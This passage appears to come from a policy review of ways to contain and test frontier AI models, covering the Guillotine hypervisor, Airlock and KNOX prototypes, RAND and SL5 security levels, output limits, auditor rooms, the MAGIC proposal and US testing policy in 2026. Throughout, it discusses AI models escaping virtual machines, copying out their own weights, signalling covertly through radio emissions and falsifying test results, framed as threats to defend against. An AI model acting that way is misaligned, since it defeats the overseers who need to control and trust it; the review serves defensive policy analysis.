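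The chips and their enclosures would also have to show any tampering, in case the model persuades a technician to alter them. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), engineers have not yet tested such protections extensively on high-performance AI chips. Much of the research concerns smart cards and other low-power devices, whereas an AI chip draws hundreds of watts, and a sealed enclosure has to let that heat out. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes a different kind of guard processor, recommends designs that operators can add to existing chips and servers. That would be quicker than waiting for new processors but would give up some of Guillotine's separation.

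Edera's engineers like the simpler hypervisor but are sceptical of the rest. They compare the flooding and burning of data centres to science fiction and ask whether the threat is realistic. They also say the paper assumes that a powerful AI will inevitably try to escape. This overstates the paper's position, which also covers accidents, and the escapes of 2026 have made the basic threat much more plausible. But those escapes do not show that burning down a data centre is necessary, and a facility could adopt the first four levels without the other two.

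They also object that an agent with permission to send emails or change software can do harm without escaping. This is a good argument against relying on Guillotine after release, but it is weaker in a test facility, where the emails can go to a simulated recipient. Their complaint that each new kind of model may need its own detector applies in both settings, and Mickens and colleagues concede that the best methods are specific to the model.

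Few companies would pay for all this voluntarily. Mickens and colleagues therefore propose laws that require the most dangerous models to run on Guillotine-style systems, with inspectors who check the enclosures and shut-off equipment in person. Companies that complied would face less legal liability if something still went wrong. The security specialist Bruce Schneier drew attention to the paper because, as he wrote in *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor* (2025), many AI safety policies "lack robust technical enforcement mechanisms".

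### Prototypes of related designs

Nobody seems to have published a prototype of Guillotine. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), from Imperial College London and Microsoft, describes the closest working system. It puts an AI agent in one virtual machine and its supervisor in another. Both are confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor protects even from the computer's operating system and hypervisor. The agent can reach files and networks only through the supervisor's machine, which checks each request against a policy and logs it. An attacker who takes over the agent's entire virtual machine still cannot change the policy or the log.

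Abdollahi and colleagues ran Airlock on a small development board, because chips with the Arm security features it needs were not yet available. They gave an agent 12 tasks, six times each, and the average time per task rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or 7%. Copying every record to an outside ledger, so that the records would survive even a takeover of the supervisor, raised the average to 95.0 seconds. Large transfers slowed more, with network throughput between the two machines falling by 51 to 70%.

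These figures are weak evidence about the bottleneck that Edera expects. The model ran at OpenAI and the agent contacted it over the internet, so Airlock never handled traffic to a graphics processor. Waiting for the model also took up most of each task, which made the added delay look small. Because the two virtual machines can share hardware, Airlock does not rule out every side channel.

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a prototype sandbox for regulators, built on existing Intel and NVIDIA hardware, that includes the graphics processor in the protected area. For each task, KNOX creates a list of permitted actions, blocks everything else and produces signed evidence that several regulators can check independently. Producing this evidence added less than 1% to the running time. But Duddu and colleagues assume that the danger comes from outsiders who plant malicious instructions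 in what the agent reads, and that the models come from trusted sources. KNOX also hides the model's weights from the regulators, while Guillotine gives the hypervisor access to the model's whole state.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) proposes small circuits, out of reach of any software, that reduce a graphics processor's access to its own memory. In simulations of an NVIDIA A100, cutting a memory resource to one-eighth slowed a language model's main calculations by up to 80%, while most other programs slowed much less. Administrators could use the circuits to slow a model rather than shut it down while they decide whether an alarm is genuine, but a slowed model can still send a harmful message if its ports are open.

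## Secure data centres: RAND's designs and the highest security level

Guillotine assumes that the model may be hostile. Most other work on securing AI data centres focuses on keeping outsiders away from the model, and uses a scale that RAND (2024) introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND interviewed more than 30 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. Its scale has five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker it should withstand.

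| Level | Attacker | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Restricted software for handling the weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
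| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The specialists rated how feasible each kind of theft was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. RAND generally assigned each security measure to the lowest level at which attackers could carry out the theft it was meant to prevent. Each level also includes all the measures from the levels below it. The number of layers rises steeply because state attackers may know about many software flaws that nobody else has found. An attacker who knows about two such flaws may get through one or two barriers, but one who knows about fifty can probably get through several in a row.

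The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND therefore defines SL5 cautiously, requiring only that one could plausibly claim the system would thwart most such operations. In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. In her May 2025 talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart informally estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3.

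The 2024 security levels cover only the theft of weights. A later RAND report extends them to algorithmic insights (the research ideas that go into a model) and identifies 44 ways to steal these insights. Thiergart considers such secrets much harder to protect than weights, because a valuable one may be only a few lines of code.

### The draft SL5 standard

Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. In March 2026 it released version 0.1 of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which is meant to stop an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and the infrastructure of a state. OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer contributed to the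 document but do not necessarily endorse all of it. The draft adds requirements to an existing US government catalogue of security controls. It covers only what takes years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and a vetted workforce.

The standard's network has no connection to any outside network. A developer would use it to train models, do research and run models for its own staff. The network may span several sites, including offices in a city such as San Francisco, joined by encrypted links. Each link passes through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether even two devices would secure a long-distance link against a state. An operator that wants a strict air gap for tests could avoid the problem by keeping the whole network in one building.

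Within this network, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", each confined to a single facility. Only software that the developer has tested and signed can run in an enclave, and nobody may write code there interactively. Experiments that a model designs and runs itself take place outside the enclave, on confined machines in the wider SL5 network.

The AI chips in an enclave must protect the model weights even from the computers that host the chips. Each chip must check a program's signature before running it, control which parts of its memory the host can read, and encrypt the data it sends to other chips. Current chips do not meet all these requirements. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, some of the protections depend on the main processor, and manufacturers' security claims do not cover physical attacks. Engineers have to build these features into a chip before production starts,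 so developers would need to negotiate with manufacturers years in advance.

The rules for buildings come mainly from the US intelligence community's standard for rooms that hold secret information. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them. People enter through a small chamber with interlocking doors, so that no one can slip in behind them. The rules forbid wireless devices, cameras and microphones. Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if protected material is locked away, or within five minutes if it is not.

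The room needs shielding against stray radio signals. The racks in an enclave need their own shielding, which must reduce a signal's power by a factor of ten billion at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. Spies are one risk, and Thiergart and colleagues also think an advanced model might vary the signals on purpose to communicate.

Every job has one of five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. All staff fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and the company screens them again every 13 to 18 months. For the most sensitive jobs, it also interviews candidates and their referees, and some restrictions continue after the employee leaves. Two people must approve critical operations on the weights.

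A company can't investigate a person as thoroughly as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting would be good enough. In her talk, Thiergart said government clearance was too slow for the AI industry, which employs many technical specialists who are not US citizens. She argued for new ways to vet these specialists, because developers could not replace them. She also warned that compartmentalising information as strictly as US secret programmes do would reduce productivity too much.

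To secure its supply chain, the operator keeps an inventory of suppliers, inspects components for counterfeits and tampering, and requires subcontractors to do the same. Thiergart and colleagues treat outside data as part of the supply chain too, since an attacker could tamper with it. Training data, prompts, code and evaluation material may contain text written to manipulate a model. The operator therefore holds all of it in a physically separate staging area until automated screening clears it, and people review what the screening flags. A test facility would have to do this for every new test it received. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that even the best available screening is insufficient against a sophisticated attacker.

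Much of the standard is still undecided. The draft gives no figure for how much data may leave an enclave, and does not settle whether an enclave needs a separate rack, room or building. It lets a company's own chief security officer or site manager certify the facility, but raises the question of whether this would provide meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Self-certification probably would not give an outside government or the public that assurance.

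NIST, the US government's standards institute, has begun to take an interest in AI data-centre security. The agenda for a NIST workshop on the subject (NIST, 2026) lists a talk by Thiergart on the SL5 draft and one by RAND on a standard for SL3. In July, NIST published its own draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which assesses AI data centres for security gaps and makes basic recommendations. Public comments closed on 25 September.

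### The output limit

SL5 includes a hardware cap on how much data can leave an enclave each second. Thiergart and colleagues want this cap to prevent theft of the weights even if the other defences fail and nobody notices the attack. The cap works because the weights of a frontier model are so large. The time needed to copy them is:

copying time = size of the weights ÷ permitted output rate

Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte. Copying them at 1 megabyte a second takes about 11.6 days. At 4 kilobytes a second, it takes about 7.9 years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete.

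| What leaves | Size | Time at 1 megabyte a second | Time at 4 kilobytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full copy of the weights | 1 terabyte | 11.6 days | 7.9 years |
| A detailed recording of a test | 1 gigabyte | 17 minutes | 2.9 days |
| A short message | 1 kilobyte | 0.001 seconds | 0.25 seconds |

A one-kilobyte message can hold a password or instructions to an accomplice, and it can be sent in a quarter of a second even at the slower rate. An output limit therefore guards against theft of the weights but not against a harmful message. It also does little to protect a research secret a few lines long.

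The 7.9-year figure also applies only if the thief wants an exact copy. A less precise version of the model, a quarter of the size, would take about two years to transfer out. The cap doesn't apply to physical media. Staff may carry larger transfers out of an enclave on encrypted drives, so the security of those transfers depends on the staff and the rules for handling the drives.

RAND's specialists disagreed about output limits in 2024. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and seriously disruptive. The disruption depends heavily on what the operator uses the model for. Models produce text in word fragments called tokens, which average about four characters in English, so a limit of 4 kilobytes a second allows roughly 1,000 tokens a second. This is plenty for a few testers reading a model's answers, but far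 too little for a public service with millions of users.

The limit would also hinder testers who wanted to take out full recordings of the model's internal activity. Thiergart and colleagues suggest processing results inside the enclave and sending out only the necessary information. In a test facility, this would mean doing most of the analysis inside.

### RAND's secure inference data centre

Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. In 2025, Thiergart listed as an open question whether inference would be possible at SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, proposes a purpose-built SL5 facility for inference. The facility is designed for running finished models while protecting them from attackers, especially the most capable states, but not for testing a model that the operators themselves distrust.

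RAND divides the facility into strictly separated partitions, so an intruder who breaks into one still has to cross a boundary to reach the next. For example, if the machines that receive users' requests are in a different partition from those that hold the weights, taking over the request-handling machines does not give the intruder the model.

A data diode lets data through in only one direction, so an attacker who gets something into the facility receives no reply by the same path and has a harder time exploring it. But an inference service has to take in questions and send out answers. If it uses one diode for each, the two together allow two-way communication with the outside world, and much of the security then depends on the equipment that checks the messages.

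RAND wants to prove mathematically that the protocols for passing messages between partitions are correct. Such a proof could show, for instance, that a component accepts and forwards only messages in an agreed format. This restriction would stop an attacker from using a malformed message to take control of the component. The proof would not show whether a correctly formatted answer contains dangerous advice, the same gap that came up in the undecidability debate.

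The high-assurance components are formally verified, using a method that RAND describes as running from concept to circuit. Large programs are very hard to verify this way, so the design includes only the features that the facility needs. Leaving out general-purpose features also gives attackers fewer opportunities.

Limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the facility much less flexible, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than for general use. RAND says operators can build such centres today with proven technologies, but its summary gives no figures for cost, performance or construction time. RAND also recommends that detailed design and prototyping begin, so its confidence seems to come from the maturity of the components rather than experience with a complete facility.

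This is much more optimistic than RAND's statement two years earlier that SL5 was not possible. The difference probably has a lot to do with the facility's purpose. In 2024 RAND was considering developers that train models, do research on them and offer them online, and it called for more research on how to serve a model at SL5. The 2026 design drops most of these requirements. The SL5 Task Force still wants to support training and research, and it remains uncertain whether suitable chips will be available in time.

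### The model as an insider

In her talk, Thiergart argued that security teams should treat advanced models as a new type of insider threat. Like an employee, a model inside a data centre is already past the outer defences, and it may act with more autonomy than security teams have dealt with before. "I think we cannot contain ASI" (artificial superintelligence), she said, because no system specification could do so indefinitely. She still considered strong containment worthwhile because it could prevent a model from immediately copying itself out or taking control of the data centre, giving people time to find better solutions.

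This is a judgement about how long barriers will last, and the talk offers no proof of it. It also differs from the theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues, which concerns whether anyone can always identify harmful behaviour. If Thiergart is right, the problem is less severe for a test facility than for a permanent service, because a test may last only days or weeks, after which the operator can switch the model off. But the operator would still need some reason to think the container will hold that long, and a superintelligence might escape sooner.

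The SL5 draft recognises misaligned models, whose goals conflict with their developers' intentions, as a distinct insider threat, but it has no measures specific to them. Thiergart and colleagues leave these to future versions and note that defences against states overlap substantially with defences against such models. The overlap is large when a model tries to copy its own weights out of the facility, as a thief would, and smaller when it tries to falsify a test result or influence the people who read it.

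Some rules for human insiders, such as reference checks and confidentiality agreements, don't work on a model. Limited privileges and continuous monitoring apply to models as well as people. The two-person rule also applies, as long as both approvals come from humans. Two copies of the same model would probably make the same decision.

The physical measures need little change for testing. Shielding, wired equipment and controlled entry block unintended channels whether the attacker is inside or outside the facility. The output limit would prevent an untrusted model from quickly sending out its own weights. Partitions would also help, provided they can withstand an attack from the partition that contains the model.

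The data paths would need to be arranged differently from those in an inference data centre, which delivers the model's answers to its users. In a dangerous-capability test, someone has to examine the answers before they leave the facility, so output would be much slower than in an ordinary inference service.

Elicitation is harder to do with fixed software, and a hacking test also requires the model to write and run new code. The SL5 draft puts model-written code outside the weight enclaves, on physical or virtual machines with limited privileges, but these machines are still part of the wider network that the developer uses for research. OpenAI's agents have already found ways out of virtual machines, so a model that did the same here might reach valuable research systems. A test facility would be safer if it ran such experiments on a separate network with nothing valuable on it.

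Chip security also conflicts with the tools testers need to monitor a model. SL5 chips prevent the host computer from reading their protected memory, so that an intruder who controls the host cannot steal the weights, but Guillotine's hypervisor has to read the model's memory to detect misbehaviour. The SL5 draft allows researchers to study a model's internals within an enclave, but only with software that the developer has tested and signed. Testers would therefore have to prepare their monitoring tools in advance and get approval for every change.

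In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing output by removing a model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. Users may not miss the reasoning, but discarding it would be a mistake in a test facility because testers can use it as evidence of what the model was trying to do. The facility would have to store the full record inside and give investigators access to it there.

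### What developers have promised

Developers describe their security commitments in documents called frontier safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published by researchers at SaferAI in December 2025, scores the frameworks of 12 companies. Scores ranged from 0% to 74% for containment measures, which the paper defines as information security controls that prevent a model from being stolen or from escaping by copying itself out.

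The researchers scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores. Overall scores were much lower than the best containment score, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could improve a lot by adopting their competitors' commitments.

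The researchers assessed whether a company's framework contained each commitment, without judging how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it, so a containment score of 74% does not mean that a company has 74% of the security it needs. They also acknowledge that the scoring is partly subjective. Their definition of containment focuses on the model's weights, so a company could score well without committing to block internet access for the code that a model runs during a test.

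The researchers found that measures against loss of control were especially underdeveloped and companies typically described open research directions instead. Many frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, which leaves the decision to the company.

The scores apply to the 2025 versions of the frameworks, which companies revise. Newer versions are not necessarily stronger, because the researchers found that some earlier revisions had weakened commitments without a clear justification. The scores also predate the restrictions on internet access that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in October 2026. Those restrictions are changes in practice, and a company that doesn't add them to its framework may be able to reverse them without breaking any commitment there.

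California's SB 53 gives the frameworks some legal force. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers the internal use of their models, and it allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. It is still unclear what counts as a violation, and vague wording will make violations difficult to prove.

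## Testing by outsiders: secure rooms, an international facility and the US government's programme

Developers write their own safety frameworks and mostly judge for themselves whether they have followed them. Outside testers could check, but a thorough check needs deep access to the model, and each person given that access adds to the risk of a leak. On 4 December 2026, Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's security is at or just below the third of RAND's five levels, which would not keep out a determined state. The claim comes from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it. The same day, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems.

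The schemes for giving outsiders access to a model while keeping it secure differ mainly in whether the developer, an international body or a government holds the model during the test.

### Auditors in a secure room

Outsiders usually access a model through an application programming interface (API), sending text to the developer's servers and getting text back, while the weights stay with the developer. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish argue that this access is too limited for a good audit. To find out whether a model can explain something it refuses to discuss, an auditor can only try different wordings. If none works, the auditor may just not have found the right one.

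With the weights, the auditor can calculate gradients, which show how a small change in an input or a weight would change the model's answer, and use them to search systematically for inputs that defeat the safeguards. The auditor can also retrain the model slightly so that it stops refusing, and then see what it knows. Volkov and colleagues say that interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, is almost impossible without this kind of access.

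But people leak weights. The French developer Mistral had reportedly shared a model of 70 billion weights with a few other companies, and in January 2024 an employee of one of them leaked it. Meta's LLaMA appeared on the message board 4chan a week after Meta announced it, while the company was still releasing it gradually to researchers and partners. The post acknowledges that neither leak came from an audit, but treats them as relevant because an auditor with a copy of the weights poses much the same risk as a business partner with one.

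The post therefore proposes bringing auditors to the weights, in rooms modelled on those that governments use for classified material. Visitors leave their phones and belongings at the door. Soundproofing and electromagnetic shielding keep signals in, staff regularly search the room for devices left behind, and armed guards protect it. Auditors can work as they like inside, but they cannot carry paper or storage devices in or out. The SL5 draft bases its building rules on the same kind of room, but its aim is to keep outsiders away from the weights rather than to give selected outsiders access.

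The room protects a model's weights because they are too large for a person to copy out by hand. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes. Someone typing one character for each byte, at ten characters a second, would need about 440 years to copy it. Like the output limit in the SL5 draft, the room can't stop small secrets from leaving, because an auditor can remember a training method or a phrase that defeats a safeguard.

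Auditors also have to bring their findings out, and the proposal does not specify who decides what their report may contain. If the developer decides, it can remove embarrassing details as well as dangerous ones. This seems a bigger weakness than the risk of theft. Better shielding would not fix it, but an independent reviewer agreed on before the audit might.

Volkov and colleagues did not design the room to hold a hostile model either. They say it would need its own computers or a link to suitable ones elsewhere. A room with its own computers and no outside connection could be a small air-gapped test facility. If the room is instead linked to the developer's data centre, it only gives testers a secure place to work, and the model is exactly as isolated as that data centre.

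The post describes such rooms as giving a lot of security for a little investment, but does not yet calculate the costs. It suggests using existing rooms at universities or setting up temporary ones. A footnote leaves open whether working in one would reduce an auditor's productivity by 20%, by half or by a factor of ten. If an auditor had 30 days with a model before its release, a tenfold loss would leave three days' worth of work.

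A cheaper option is a locked-down laptop with no ports and just enough software to log in to the developer's research system. The developer could monitor it for unusual activity and lock it remotely. These restrictions make copying slow, but they don't stop someone from photographing the screen at home.

### MAGIC: one facility for the world

Under the secure-room approach, developers can build any model they like, and auditors test it only afterwards. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, consider this too late, because a model might become dangerous during training. They propose a single international facility with a monopoly on the most advanced AI development. Its staff would monitor each model throughout training and stop the run if dangerous abilities appeared.

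Everywhere else, a global moratorium would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computation. The paper suggests 10²⁴ operations. Member states would require cloud companies to block larger runs, and would later track advanced chips and restrict their export. Narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, could continue as before.

The facility would start with models at about the level of GPT-4, then the most capable model, and try to build equally capable ones whose safety its researchers could prove. It would not move on to stronger models until they had that proof. This condition is very demanding because it is hard to state precisely what a proof of harmlessness should establish.

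Hausenloy and colleagues want the site to be among the most secure on Earth. It would have:

- sensitive systems air-gapped from outside networks, on specialised encrypted hardware;
- biometric entry, video surveillance, patrols and a physically isolated location in a neutral country, with Singapore as an example;
- background checks and "lifestyle monitoring" for scientists, who would work in separate compartments;
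- nondisclosure agreements backed by the threat of prison, and a ban on similar work after leaving.

The paper cites the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs with about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that "secret information can stay secret". This is a poor example because, although the project stayed hidden from the public, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union. MAGIC's air gap would not have stopped him, since he was a vetted insider who worked behind guarded fences.

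An international treaty would set up the consortium, perhaps with the United States and China as its champions. Any country could join and share in the benefits, which Hausenloy and colleagues expect to be scientific discoveries at first and large economic gains later. To reconcile open membership with secrecy, they would include many countries in the moratorium but limit the most advanced research to a few people. Member states would receive only results that had been checked and found safe to share.

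### Power, verification and willingness to join

MAGIC would give one organisation control of the world's most capable AI. Hausenloy and colleagues discuss centralisation mainly as something that could slow research, and suggest as an alternative a network of fewer than ten laboratories with independent scientific direction. They do not describe a governing body, a voting rule or a way for members to overrule the people who run the site. Sharing the benefits equally would not settle who decides what to build. They accept that a separate auditing body could complement MAGIC, but its auditors would have the original problem of needing deep access to somebody else's model.

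Verification looks easier in the paper than it would be now. An Nvidia H100 chip can sustain perhaps 400 trillion operations a second during training, so 1,000 of them would reach the threshold of 10²⁴ in about 29 days. That many chips fit in an ordinary data centre, and their owner would not need a cloud company. Hausenloy and colleagues quote an estimate that fewer than 100 organisations could assemble enough chips for a leading model, but they expected the number to grow. They also concede that better algorithms would let developers do more with less computation. They would respond by lowering the threshold, which would mean more data centres to inspect.

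Some models above the threshold are already public. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about six times the threshold. Meta published the weights of such a model in 2024, and no treaty can undo that release.

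It is also unclear why the leading states would join. Countries without a large AI industry would gain influence and benefits they could not get alone, but the United States would have to close or hand over its own companies' most advanced work. The paper sets political feasibility aside, but imagines that the United States and a few other countries might begin with national moratoriums that could grow into a treaty. It cites the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. However, industry had a substitute for those chemicals, while MAGIC would have to invent one. US policy in 2026 went the other way. The June executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

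### CAISI and the agreements of May 2026

The US government already tests models before release, on a much smaller scale. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's NIST, began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers also supply versions with reduced safeguards, so CAISI can do at least some of the elicitation needed to test for dangerous capabilities.

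The agreements provide for classified testing. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) says that CAISI will test the models in classified environments, while The Decoder says that the agreements allow it, which would leave room for unclassified tests as well.

In the same month, Ball and Frazier (2026) doubted in *Kicking the Tires* that the president could make such testing compulsory. The most plausible basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry to meet defence needs. Biden had relied on it to require AI testing in 2023, but Ball and Frazier thought that forcing a company to hand over a model did not fit any of its powers well.

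They proposed a voluntary testing period of two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found a serious hacking risk, it would tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which could then help hospitals, local governments and others prepare. Developers would have a reason to agree, because no company would want to have skipped the test just before a wave of attacks.

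### The executive order of 2 June

On 21 May, Trump rejected an order on pre-release testing a few hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). He signed a reduced version in private on 2 June. It cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to a law-firm commentary on Mondaq.

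Executive Order 14409 gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies had the same 60 days to set up a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners".

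JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) describes the access as coming 30 days before public release. The order instead counts the days back from the model's release to trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who may get it well before the public does. The government would therefore see the model earlier than JURIST suggests. But "up to" 30 days sets no minimum, so a developer that offered two days would comply.

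The order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model's usefulness for biological weapons, or its tendency to act against its developers' wishes, would not make it a covered frontier model. Under the order's terms, this part also cannot be used as authority to require licensing or approval. Representative Don Beyer, who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, criticised the order for what it still lets companies do. According to the commentary on Mondaq, participation is likely to be closer to mandatory in practice, because a company that stayed out would risk its reputation and attract scrutiny from national-security officials.

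Some evidence supports that expectation. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that the administration made Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 after talks with officials. Companies that have seen this will probably not treat a request for early access as optional.

### From published assessments to silence

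Within about a week of the order, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies implemented the order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint from the Wall Street Journal, attributes this to people familiar with the matter. CAISI continued testing internally. Officials had also told CAISI to take down its May announcement, but a copy survives in OrangeSlices AI's *DOC NIST's CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

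Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI wanted CAISI to keep its role and asked for it to have more resources. Sacks and other advisers worried that too much testing by anyone would slow releases. So the dispute was partly about secrecy and partly about which agency would be in charge.

The 60 days ran out at the beginning of August. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported on 3 August that the administration had settled the details and would discuss them with companies. The official did not describe the measurements or say how the government would report the results. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) adds that the White House had not released the document or said when companies would start to use it. Five Democratic senators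 wrote to the administration the same day, objecting to what they called a "black-box" process. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days and for a framework set out in law.

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it commits them to audits, third-party evaluations and internal controls, including controls to keep models from gaining unintended access to technical systems. The commitment on access comes close to a promise of containment, but the companies decide how to meet it. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that an executive order of the same day told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super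 Intelligence, or CAISSI.

In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its report is due after 120 days, at the start of February 2027, and is to cover standards for advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Clayton says his priority is incident reporting. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, he says developers are responsible if their products hack websites. Compulsory reports would reveal failures of isolation after they happen and could make developers more careful, but would not specify how to build a test environment.

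By November, CAISSI had no permanent leader and was still publishing nothing. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* cites two former officials who say that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people quoted in the story think that being closer to the president could bring more attention and money to the centre, whose budget of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Others fear that the White House could soften or bury findings that the industry dislikes.

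### Where the tests run

As of December 2026, the government had not said publicly where it tests models or on what computers. The order does not specify a building or network, or mention an air gap. It makes access subject to "appropriate" protections for cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. According to commentary on Mondaq, it left the details, including how to safeguard weights, to the agencies. The August framework may answer these questions, but the public has not seen it.

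Calling a test "classified" doesn't establish that it was air-gapped, because classification governs who may see information, not how computers are connected. US classified networks are separate from the public internet, but they can link many sites, so a model tested on one might be offline yet still connected to sensitive government computers. Government control doesn't guarantee isolation either, since the UK's AI Security Institute has run tests with access to the live internet.

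The published terms are compatible with at least three arrangements.

| Where the model runs | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's servers, with government testers connected remotely | The weights stay put | The link rules out an air gap, and the developer controls how deep the access goes |
| Government computers, with a delivered copy of the weights | Testers can study the whole model and check the isolation themselves | The government site becomes another target for thieves |
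| The developer's site, with cleared testers visiting | Deep access without a second copy | The developer builds and controls the test environment |

The order refers only to "access to" models, which could mean any of these. It mentions insider risk, which suggests that its drafters expected officials to handle something worth stealing, but that might be test results or confidential documents rather than weights.

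Hardware costs alone would not rule out a government-run site. A model with one terabyte of weights would fit in the memory of six Nvidia B200 processors, and a server with eight of them costs several hundred thousand dollars. CAISI could afford one or two, and the NSA presumably far more. But testers would have a month at most, and a small cluster might not complete all the attempts needed for thorough elicitation in that time.

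### Bills in Congress

The July breach of Hugging Face prompted several bills. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) surveys those under discussion in mid-September, and Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes a draft Senate negotiators were working on.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do | Stage in mid-September 2026 |
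|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Require audits that depend on a company's size; let the government license independent assessors; let the commerce secretary suspend development that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Make developers keep a way to suspend or shut down advanced systems | Introduced |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | Have NIST write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents | Announced |
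| Ban on superintelligence | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Permanently prohibit its development and deployment | Announced |
| Senate draft | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Make developers show reasonable precautions; let the commerce secretary send auditors to test products | Under negotiation |

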